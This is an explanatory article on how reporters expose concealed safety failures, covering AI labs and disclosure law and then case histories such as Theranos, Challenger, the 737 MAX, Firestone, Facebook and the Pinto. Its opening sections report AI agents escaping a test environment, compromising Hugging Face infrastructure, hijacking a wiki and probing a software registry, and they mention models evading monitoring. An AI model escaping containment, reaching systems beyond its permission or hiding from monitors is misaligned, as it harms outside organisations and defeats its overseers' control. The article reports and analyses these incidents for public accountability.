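# Investigative journalism and the exposure of safety failures at AI labs

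## How hidden safety problems reach reporters, and why AI labs are hard to see into

In investigative journalism, a reporter independently establishes facts of public importance that somebody has kept hidden. Reporters have investigated the makers of cars, drugs, aircraft and medical devices this way for decades, usually with help from people inside the company. A newer question is whether the same methods work on AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

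In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) got out of the labs' tests and into other organisations' computers. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and it disclosed this only after independent researchers had found out. Nolan concluded that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

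AI labs are hard to see into partly because outsiders can't take their products apart and compare them with the company's claims, as they could with a car. A lab's model runs on its own or its suppliers' servers, and customers see only what the model produces. The company may also use a stronger version internally that no customer has used, and it keeps the logs of training runs and internal tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. The report lists safety and security practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders lack information, and these are where one would look for a concealed fault.

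### The basic terms

A safety failure is a fault in a product, a test or a company's conduct that endangers people or breaks the company's own safety commitments. One test failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab that promises a risk assessment with every new model and then skips one has also had a safety failure, even if nobody is harmed.

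An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows of a fault from working at the company. Insiders become whistleblowers when they report wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. If an engineer tells the state attorney general that a colleague altered test results, California law gives the engineer protection from dismissal that it does not give for telling a reporter the same facts.

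Two kinds of contract terms, often confused, keep insiders quiet. A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing a company's confidential information, so an engineer bound by one may not share unpublished test results. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is based entirely on public facts. A former employee under such a clause could not post that the lab's safety policy is weak, even if the policy is on the lab's website.

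A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The mixture of data used in a training run is a typical example. Trade secrets are awkward for reporters because the same document can reveal both a trade secret and a safety failure. For example, a log that shows how a model got around its monitoring also shows how the monitoring works.

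### Four routes to a reporter

Reporters learn about hidden safety problems most directly from insiders. An insider can explain what a test was for, who saw the result and what managers then decided, and often nobody wrote any of that down. But most insiders know only their own part of the company. Some have a grievance, and nearly all risk losing a job or a reference.

A leaked memo, chat thread or test report shows what the company knew and when, and whoever wrote it was usually not writing for a reporter. It can still mislead, because it may be a draft that somebody corrected a week later, or a reader who does not know the project may mistake a routine warning for an alarming one. Files also carry traces that can lead the company back to the source, which is one reason reporters often describe a document without publishing it.

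The third route is through public and court records. Companies file papers with regulators, and opponents in a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal documents, some of which end up in open court files. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state claims that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A complaint is one side's allegation, and reporters should treat it as such. The exhibits and sworn testimony that may follow are more useful to them. The attorney general had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, but the answers go to investigators first, and the public may wait a long time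 to read them.

Sometimes the public record is the company's own promise, which anyone can compare with what the company has released. In September 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation.

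Finally, somebody outside the company may test the product or notice what it does. Independent researchers revealed both the wiki hijacking and an episode at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. This route exposes no insider, and other people can often repeat the observation. But it works only if the fault leaves a trace outside the company. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside the lab's own network, a reporter must again rely on people and documents.

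### Corroboration and the request for comment

Information that arrives by any of these routes still has to be corroborated, which means checking it against documents, other sources or independent tests. The sources have to be independent of each other. Two engineers who both heard about a failed test from the same colleague count as one source, so a careful reporter asks each person whether they ran the test, read the log or heard about it from someone else. To check a document, the reporter verifies details that a forger would be unlikely to get right, such as the date of a meeting or the name of an internal tool, and shows the technical parts to a specialist with no stake in the matter.

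The strongest way to check a source's claim about an AI model is to repeat the test, but reporters often cannot do this. An outsider cannot run a model that the company has not released. A released model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, and the company may have changed it since the source's test, so failing to reproduce a fault does not show that the source was wrong.

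Before publication, the reporter also sends the company the specific claims and asks for a response by a deadline. This request for comment gives the company a fair chance to answer and the reporter a last chance to catch a mistake. If the company doesn't reply, that neither confirms nor refutes the claims. The request also alerts the company, which can then announce the fault first in its own words or start looking for the source.

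A company's reply, before or after publication, often confirms part of a claim and leaves the rest in dispute. In September 2026, researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

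### What the labs must disclose, and to whom

As of early December 2026, the law mostly requires AI labs to report safety incidents to a government office rather than publish them. Reporters would need fewer sources if the labs had to make these incidents public.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the Act. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

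Much hangs on the word "serious". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduced, covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

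An agent that gets into another company's servers and does little damage does not obviously fit the term. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission has drafted guidance on the term, but only for a separate duty that concerns high-risk AI systems. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported that incident but, according to Euractiv, filed nothing on RubyGems or the wiki. Euractiv took this as a hint that the company reads the duty narrowly.

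Outsiders know even that much only because reporters asked. Article 55 names authorities as the recipients of a report and gives the public no right to see it. The answers reporters get can also be confusing. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, when asked about the wiki on 7 September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The spokesperson presumably meant the report on Hugging Face, given what Euractiv learned eleven days later.

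California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text CounselStack reproduces. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

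California's SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the hack, its most prominent incident, in its home state, although it did report it to Brussels.

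Reporters also cannot use a public records request to get the reports that companies do file, because SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act. Officials may share the reports with the legislature and the governor, but possibly with passages redacted as trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) noted. The same exemption covers the summaries of risk from internal use of their models that large developers send to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. An earlier version of the bill would have made those risk assessments public.

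Under SB 53, the public can see each large developer's safety framework, which the developer must review every year, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the contents of both, including the results of catastrophic-risk assessments.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency reports (SB 53) | Everyone | Yes |
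| Critical-safety-incident report (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | No; a yearly anonymised summary begins in 2027 |
| Summary of risks from internal use (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Serious-incident report (Article 55) | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No right to see it |
| Any other incident | Whomever the company chooses | Only if the company publishes it |

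On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing unexpected model behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. This is more than the law required. But the company writes the criteria, picks the cases and can drop the scheme, and outsiders cannot count the incidents it leaves out.

SB 53 also gives the state no systematic way to check whether a lab has kept its published commitments. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would have to come from "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The group was arguing against copying the law nationally and had reason to stress the law's gaps. But the Midas Project's complaint, which reached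 the public through the press, fits the prediction fairly well.

These rules are changing. The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and has since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed reporting by Euronews. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. On 18 November the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these are not yet law. The first yearly summary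 of California's incident reports, due on 1 January 2027, will not name any company.

### The kinds of evidence

Existing evidence can partly answer whether journalism can fill this gap. Case histories from other industries show, step by step, how concealed faults came out and how reporters got the engineering wrong. But people remember the successes, so these cases can't show how often the method works. Statistical studies give a better estimate, though they count only misconduct that someone eventually discovered. Statutes and court rulings determine what an insider or a reporter may legally do, while the labs' contracts, policies and dismissals show what a potential source stands to lose in practice. Published stories about AI labs show which routes have worked there so far, and the agent incidents of 2026 show how much outsiders can find without a source inside the company.

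## Case histories: five times reporting exposed a concealed fault

Between 1986 and 2021, reporters exposed concealed faults in a blood test, a space shuttle, an airliner, a tyre and a social network. In every case, people inside the organisation knew about the problem months or years before the public did. But the reporters found those people in different ways, and some had far more help than others from accidents, courts and regulators.

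### Theranos, 2015

Theranos, a Californian start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that it could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued the company at $9 billion. John Carreyrou's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Wall Street Journal, 2015) reported that in December 2014 the company routinely used its own testing device, the Edison, for only 15 of its more than 240 tests, according to a former senior employee. It ran the others on machines bought from other companies, about 60 of them with finger-prick samples diluted to make up the volume and about 130 with ordinary samples from the arm.

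Laboratory staff at Theranos knew its tests were unreliable. Erika Cheung, who joined in 2013 straight from college, repeatedly saw quality-control tests fail and was told to delete data points, according to Tech Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower's path to coming forward?* *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025) reports her colleague Tyler Shultz's recollection that when the lab team tested themselves for syphilis, more than 20 percent got a false positive. In April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes to complain of doctored research and ignored quality checks. Sunny Balwani, the company's president, belittled his mathematics in reply, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Shultz's grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the Theranos board and did not believe him either.

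The tip came from Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri who had read a magazine profile of Holmes and posted a sceptical note on his blog. Richard Fuisz, an inventor who had lost a patent case against Holmes, saw the note and contacted him. Fuisz had just made contact with Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, who had recently left Theranos. Clapper passed this on to Carreyrou. The tip was weak evidence because it was third-hand and came through a man with a grudge. Carreyrou told Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school radio programme, that he would have been more sceptical without a primary source. One long conversation with Rosendorff convinced him that Theranos was a fraud. He then needed corroboration, which Shultz and Cheung supplied.

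His best engineering evidence came from a routine regulatory check. American laboratories have to prove their accuracy to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). An outside body sends each laboratory samples, and the laboratory passes if its results are close to those of its peers. In early 2014, Theranos staff split some of these samples between Edisons and machines bought from other companies. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. When an employee asked which set to report, Balwani replied in an email, copying Holmes, that the samples should never have been run on Edisons. Former employees said he then ordered them to report only the results from the bought machines. Federal rules require a laboratory to handle the check samples exactly as it handles patients' samples, and the former employees said Theranos was routinely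 using Edisons to run those four tests on patients.

The emails contained the company's own comparison and the rule set the standard, so Carreyrou did not have to work out for himself how accurately an Edison measures vitamin D. He also had a written opinion from an expert with no stake in the matter. Shultz had used an alias to describe the practice to New York state's public-health laboratory, where an official replied that it sounded like "a form of PT cheating", meaning cheating on proficiency tests. Theranos answered that its unusual technology had no peer group and that it had been open with regulators about its procedures.

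Carreyrou also found patients whose alarming results were not confirmed when another laboratory or a hospital repeated the tests. These cases alone would have been weak evidence because, as Theranos said, results differ between laboratories. In *Bad Blood* (2018), he describes having his own blood drawn at both Theranos and a competitor and getting conflicting results.

Theranos fought the reporting. It called its sample preparation methods trade secrets and for more than five months declined requests to interview Holmes. A lawyer threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, a Theranos biochemist, after she spoke to Carreyrou. Theranos staff visited patients and health workers who had talked to the Journal and asked some of them to sign statements saying the newspaper had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused. Shultz had spoken anonymously, but the company guessed who he was. Lawyers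 pressed him over his confidentiality agreement and private investigators followed him, he told NPR in *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'*.

The Journal published on 15 October 2015, but CMS had already received complaints about Theranos, so the newspaper deserves at most part of the credit for the federal inspection. New York had forwarded Shultz's complaint to CMS in April 2014, apparently without much effect, and Cheung wrote to the agency in September 2015. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* refers to a "recertification and complaint survey" whose on-site part ended on 20 November. The agency found "immediate jeopardy" to patients, and in July 2016 it barred Holmes from the laboratory business for two years, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. By Carreyrou's count, Theranos voided nearly a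 million test results, and about 76,000 people in Arizona got their money back.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four charges of defrauding investors and acquitted her on four that concerned patients. A second jury convicted Balwani on both kinds of charge. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld the convictions, the sentences and $452 million in restitution (Nguyen, *USA v. Holmes*, 2025). Holmes, who is serving 135 months, will move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

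### The Challenger O-rings, 1986

Unlike the Theranos investigation, reporting on the space shuttle Challenger began with a disaster, which millions of people had watched on television. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of synthetic-rubber O-rings sealed each joint. In cold weather the rubber sprang back slowly, so hot gas could get past the rings before they sealed.

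NASA would not discuss the cause. According to CBS News' *Voyage Into History*, Jay Barbree of NBC reported within days, from unnamed sources, that film pointed to a rupture near a joint of the right-hand booster. On 9 February the New York Times reported on internal NASA documents in which staff had warned of this danger. Richard Cook, a budget analyst at NASA headquarters, had given the newspaper the documents. He had written one of them himself in July 1985, after talking to the agency's engineers. The Times needed little engineering expertise of its own, because the people who understood the seals had already written down their judgement and the newspaper only had to establish that the documents were genuine.

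The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) entered the article as an exhibit for its session of 10 February. In a closed session that day, NASA handed over its memoranda on the O-rings. The commission's chairman said the next morning that officials had complied fully with the request for them. The timing suggests that the article prompted the request, though the commission would probably have examined the O-rings anyway. Time's *Zeroing in on the O Rings* said the disclosures that week had upstaged the commission.

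On 20 February Howard Berkes and Daniel Zwerdling of NPR reported something the memos had not revealed. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. Two of the engineers told the reporters this in separate interviews in Utah and Alabama. The argument took place on a conference call that nobody had recorded, and two matching accounts from people who were there are about as good a check as a reporter can get on an unrecorded conversation.

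The engineers' account has held up. Thiokol at first officially recommended a delay. NASA officials, who had already postponed the launch five times, objected that the engineers could not prove the O-rings would fail, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Brian Russell, then a programme manager at Thiokol, told NPR four decades later that "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe" (The Public's Radio, *40 years after Challenger*). The engineers could show that the risk had gone up, but not that the seals would fail that morning.

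Anonymity protected sources better here than at Theranos. Of NPR's two sources, Bob Ebeling did not let the network name him until 2016, while Roger Boisjoly testified publicly within weeks of the broadcast. Those who testified had less protection, and Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had told the commission about the call. It reinstated him only after members of Congress threatened its contracts. NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and did not fly another shuttle until September 1988.

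### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

The engineers who evaluated the Boeing 737 MAX also had doubts that did not reach the public in time. After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, attention turned to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. A single false reading could set it off because Boeing designed MCAS to read only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle on any given flight, as Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times explained in *FAA cautions airlines on maintenance of sensors*.

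Gates covered aerospace in a city full of Boeing engineers, which no doubt helped. According to Bloomberg News' *Boeing, FAA Oversight of 737 Max Was Flawed*, current and former engineers who had taken part in the safety evaluations, or knew them well, talked to him on condition of anonymity. They led him to the safety analysis Boeing had submitted to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* (2019), Gates compared the analysis with the aircraft Boeing went on to sell.

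The clearest discrepancy was in how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail. Boeing's safety analysis gave a limit of 0.6 degrees at a time, but after flight tests Boeing had raised it to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. The analysis also omitted that MCAS reset itself whenever the pilot responded, so it could move the tail again. The tail could travel a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full movements brought it close to its limit. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, and under the usual safety rules even that rating should have ruled out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

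Readers could check these findings more easily than a claim that the software was dangerous, which would have left them choosing between competing experts. Anyone can compare 0.6 with 2.5, and the Indonesian investigators had published flight-recorder data that showed MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. Gates could report the findings without flying the plane or running its software, neither of which he was able to do.

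Boeing defended itself by pointing to the regulator's approval. Gates's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that in December 2018, seven weeks after the crash, Boeing repeatedly stated in slides presented to the FAA that there was "No process violation or non-compliance". It later gave the newspaper much the same answer. But the approval was part of the problem, because FAA managers had pressed their own engineers to delegate safety assessments to Boeing and to approve the results quickly. The New York Times later found that the regulator had handed the company nearly complete control over the MAX and that some key officials knew little about MCAS (reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*).

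The Seattle Times put its findings to Boeing and the FAA on 6 March 2019. Four days later a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The newspaper published its story on 17 March, after regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft, so the story cannot have caused the grounding. It explained to the public and Congress why the FAA had certified an aircraft with this fault, and was part of the coverage that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2020. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once per event. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and a month later Congress tightened the rules on delegating safety work to manufacturers.

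### Firestone tyres, 2000

KHOU-TV, a local station in Houston, exposed a fault in Firestone tyres without a secret source, because much of the evidence was in court files. The tread and outer steel belt of certain tyres peeled off at speed, and the vehicle, usually a Ford Explorer, rolled over. Plaintiffs filed the first lawsuits in 1992 and had filed nearly 200 by 2000, according to CBS News' *Hush Money?* Most ended in settlements. Before Firestone handed over internal documents, it required the plaintiffs' lawyers to agree to protective orders that barred them from sharing the documents. A document that a judge later unsealed showed that customers had returned more than 1,400 tyres from a single plant in 1992 because of actual or suspected belt separation.

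*Local Heroes* (Shepard, 2000) describes how the station came across the story. In November 1999, the reporter Anna Werner made a routine call to a local lawyer, who mentioned an odd case of "tread separation". That case led nowhere, but the lawyer referred her to a colleague, who referred her to others. By January, Werner and the producer David Raziq had found more than two dozen crashes and nearly 30 deaths.

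The KHOU reporters did not know whether they had found an unusually high number of cases. Firestone had made 14.4 million of the suspect tyres, and some tyres of every brand fail. Werner called Joan Claybrook, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), who had ordered an earlier Firestone recall in 1978. She guessed that the true number of cases was about 20 times as high, but this was only an informed guess. Several of the station's other experts regularly testified against tyre companies. KHOU also found a former plant worker, Alan Hogan, who said on camera that colleagues under pressure to meet quotas sometimes used rubber that was too old. "We were not able to say conclusively that this is a problem," Raziq said later. KHOU presented the problem as a question in its nine-minute report of 7 February 2000.

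Firestone replied within three days with a letter to the station's owner, quoted in Poynter (2002), that complained of "falsehoods and misrepresentations" and accused the journalists of letting injury lawyers co-opt them. KHOU's news director admitted worrying about a ruinous lawsuit, but the station kept reporting, largely because viewers kept calling about their own crashes. *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001) notes that the agency had received just 46 complaints about the tyres during the 1990s, when Firestone sold about 47 million of them. KHOU broadcast the agency's hotline number, and complaints doubled between March and May.

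Even so, when NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 2 May, it knew of only four deaths, far fewer than the station had found in lawyers' files three months earlier. The New York Times later blamed the lawyers, saying they had not told the agency about their cases. Strategic Safety, a consultancy, disputed this in a statement that Just Auto published.

More disclosures followed over the summer. Firestone had given one plaintiff's lawyer, under a court order, records that listed nearly 1,100 complaints and 57 lawsuits, according to Roberts & Roberts' *Media Coverage*. Two judges refused to keep testimony secret. On 31 July KHOU reported that Ford was already replacing the tyres in Venezuela as a "customer satisfaction initiative". National newspapers, which had ignored the story for six months, began to cover it. On 9 August Firestone recalled all 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of which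 were still on the road.

The engineering proof came last, in NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001). Investigators imaged the inside of used tyres and found far worse cracking than in other makes. The strip of rubber that should keep cracks from starting between the steel belts was generally too thin. Complaints on file by then linked the tyres to 192 deaths. In late 2000, Congress had already passed the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to report much more to NHTSA, including recalls abroad, and adds criminal penalties.

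### The Facebook Files, 2021

People could eventually examine Theranos's device, Boeing's aircraft and Firestone's tyres. At Facebook, which is now called Meta and trains AI models, outsiders could see individual posts but not how the company's ranking systems affected users as a whole. Facebook's own researchers could see those effects, and they had written down much of what they found.

Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal approached Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, in December 2020, soon after the company broke up the election misinformation team she worked on. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of research, presentations and staff discussions. She needed no special access, because most employees could search the internal network that held much of the material. The Journal began publishing *The Facebook Files* on 13 September. One article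 revealed that at least 5.8 million prominent users were at least partly exempt from normal enforcement of the rules. Another quoted a company slide stating that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls.

Facebook did not deny that the documents were real, which largely settled what managers had known. Whether the product was at fault was harder to establish. The company answered that the one-in-three figure referred to girls who already had such problems, and that some of the studies were small. The objection had some merit, since the slide's headline was broader than the survey behind it. No outsider could repeat the research with Facebook's data, so readers had to weigh the slide against the company's notes on it.

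Haugen was also better prepared than the other sources. With help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal group, she gave copies of the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. She also filed at least eight complaints with the SEC that Facebook had misled investors. The complaints brought her under federal whistleblower rules that would not have covered a disclosure to the Journal alone. She stayed anonymous until 3 October, when she named herself on television, and testified before the Senate two days later.

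The results were modest compared with a recall. Facebook paused its plans for an Instagram for children under 13 and limited employees' access to one another's research on these topics. Congress held hearings but passed no law on the subject before its session ended in January 2023. In October 2023, dozens of states sued the company over harm to young users.

### What made them possible, and what an AI lab offers

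| Case | Insiders | What outsiders could test | Accident before publication | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Former laboratory director, several staff | Patients' blood, at another laboratory | None | CMS, prosecutors |
| Challenger | A NASA analyst, two Thiokol engineers | O-ring rubber, in cold water | Yes, 7 deaths | Presidential commission, NASA |
| 737 MAX | Several engineers | Nothing directly; flight-recorder data | Two crashes, 346 deaths | FAA and foreign regulators, Congress |
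| Firestone | One former plant worker | Failed tyres | Dozens of crashes | NHTSA, courts |
| Facebook | One main source | Very little | None | SEC, Congress, states |

Each of these stories needed inside sources, but how many depended on what had been written down and who could read it. Carreyrou needed several people because so much of what happened at Theranos was spoken. Haugen could supply nearly all of the Facebook story herself because the company had written so much down and she could find it. AI labs also rely on written tests, logs and chat threads, so in principle one well-placed person could reveal a great deal. But if a lab restricts each team to its own files, as Facebook began to do after Haugen left, a reporter has to piece the story together from several people.

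The 737 MAX is a more useful precedent for AI labs than Theranos or Firestone because outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model, and Gates could not examine Boeing's software either. He found a document in which Boeing had told a regulator what its system could do, and compared it with what the system did. Reporters could do the same with the risk assessments that labs now publish or file, provided an insider shows them the underlying test results. They could look for a stated limit that the product later exceeded, such as Boeing's 0.6 degrees.

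It also mattered that Carreyrou and Gates could each point to an existing rule. A laboratory must treat check samples like patients' samples, and a system whose failure would be hazardous must not depend on a single sensor. AI has few such technical rules, so a reporter can usually hold a lab only to the safety framework that the lab wrote and can revise.

Accidents helped reporters because they left wreckage, flight recorders, bereaved families and lawsuits, and made official inquiries unavoidable. The Hugging Face attack was a milder case. It left a victim outside the lab with an interest in knowing what had happened. A failure that stays on the lab's own servers leaves no such victim, which makes it more like Theranos's split samples.

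After reporting exposes a fault, somebody has to be able to act on it. CMS could bar people from the laboratory business, NHTSA could press for a recall and the FAA could ground an aircraft. All three could also demand data that no reporter would get. The SEC had no power over how Instagram worked, and Instagram changed much less. AI labs fall somewhere in between. The EU's AI Office and California can act against them, but the labs have no operating certificate like the one Theranos stood to lose.

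Because these five investigations all succeeded, the features they share may be just as common among investigations that came to nothing. One such failure is on record. In 1996, four years before the recall, another Houston station, KPRC, reported three crashes involving Firestone tyres and Ford Explorers, one of which had killed a television reporter. Firestone promised to investigate. KPRC's reporter left for another job in 1997, and the station never returned to the story, although it involved fatal accidents and the same tyre, car and regulator as the later, successful investigation.

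## Case histories: when reporters got the engineering wrong or missed the fault

KPRC found a real fault but dropped the story. Other newsrooms ran their stories but got the engineering wrong, including in three famous American reports on dangerous cars between 1977 and 1992. In the following decades, reporters also missed some of the most serious faults until someone else had found them.

### The Ford Pinto, 1977

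Ford's Pinto, which went on sale in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision could push it against protruding bolts. In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Mark Dowie reported that Ford had run 11 crash tests before production, at an average of 31 miles per hour. The tank survived in only three of the cars, each with a protective part that Ford then left out of the production model. Dowie also wrote that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people and perhaps 900. He wrote that Ford had put off a repair because it had calculated in an internal memo, at $200,000 per life, that an $11 improvement cost more than the deaths it would prevent.

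Dowie worked from documents in a consumer group's files, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*. Lawyers suing Ford had supplied much of that material, and Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer, later said he had also been a major source, as *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) notes.

NHTSA's own tests of the Pinto supported the earlier crash-test results. One car lost all its fuel in less than a minute after an impact at about 30 miles per hour. Ford's recall letter, which Ditlow (2011) sent to NHTSA in *PE10-031 Docket Submission*, shows that the company recalled 1.4 million cars in June 1978 while disputing that they were unreasonably dangerous.

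Dowie's estimate of the deaths was too high. Gary Schwartz, a law professor who re-examined the case in 1991, put the deaths in rear-end Pinto fires at 27, according to WardsAuto. That count may miss some cases, but it is hard to see how the true number could reach 500. Dowie could have checked his estimate against federal accident data. According to figures Ford presented in court, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally.

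The Ford Pinto had a real weakness in one uncommon type of crash. The Chevrolet Vega passed rear crash tests that the Pinto failed, and in a later Ford analysis the Pinto's death rate in rear-end fires was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) relays Malcolm Gladwell's argument that Ford had engineered the Pinto no differently from its rivals, which overstates the similarity.

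Dowie's reading of the memo was easier to check, because Mother Jones (1977) printed its table. The table listed benefits of $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, and costs of $137 million, at $11 each for 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. Only a little over two million Pintos were on the road, so the calculation cannot have been about the Pinto alone. The table's heading also refers to a rollover test, while the Pinto's problem was with rear-end collisions. Ford had sent the memo to federal officials to argue against a safety rule for all vehicles, using those officials' own figure for the value of a life. Dowie reported the officials' part in this, yet he presented the memo as Ford's reason for not fixing the Pinto.

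The errors damaged Ford's reputation more than the evidence justified, and they may have misled car buyers. In 1975 and 1976, the Pinto's overall death rate was slightly below the average for small cars, and the Volkswagen Beetle's was well above it. An owner who swapped a Pinto for a Beetle out of fear was probably less safe as a result.

### The Audi 5000, 1986

Reporters had identified the right part of the Pinto, but CBS's 60 Minutes blamed the wrong part of the Audi 5000 in a broadcast that the archive of IRE, an association of investigative reporters, dates to 23 November 1986. Drivers had reported that the car shot forward or backward at full power when they shifted out of Park, however hard they braked. The programme interviewed six people who said this had happened to them, according to Auto Service World's *Rushing to Judgment*. It also showed an Audi's accelerator pedal going down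 with nobody touching it. Viewers were not told that an expert witness against Audi had produced the effect by drilling into the transmission and pumping in compressed air. The Truth About Cars' *The Best Of TTAC* (2010) calls the clip deceptive and irrelevant, since nobody had claimed that Audis were taking off without a driver.

NHTSA then commissioned a study of ten car models, two of them Audi 5000s. In *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) looked for a fault that could cause full engine power and brake failure at the same time and then disappear, but found no plausible one. Brakes that fail leave physical evidence, and only a handful of the thousands of cars in the complaints had any. They concluded that when a car showed no fault, the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

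Audi was partly to blame. In some of its cars, a fault in the idle stabiliser, which controls engine speed at rest, could push the car forward for up to two seconds. The push was much weaker than full power but could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. All the models with high complaint rates also had pedals whose position or feel made this mistake more likely. 60 Minutes could have accurately reported that the car's design encouraged a dangerous error.

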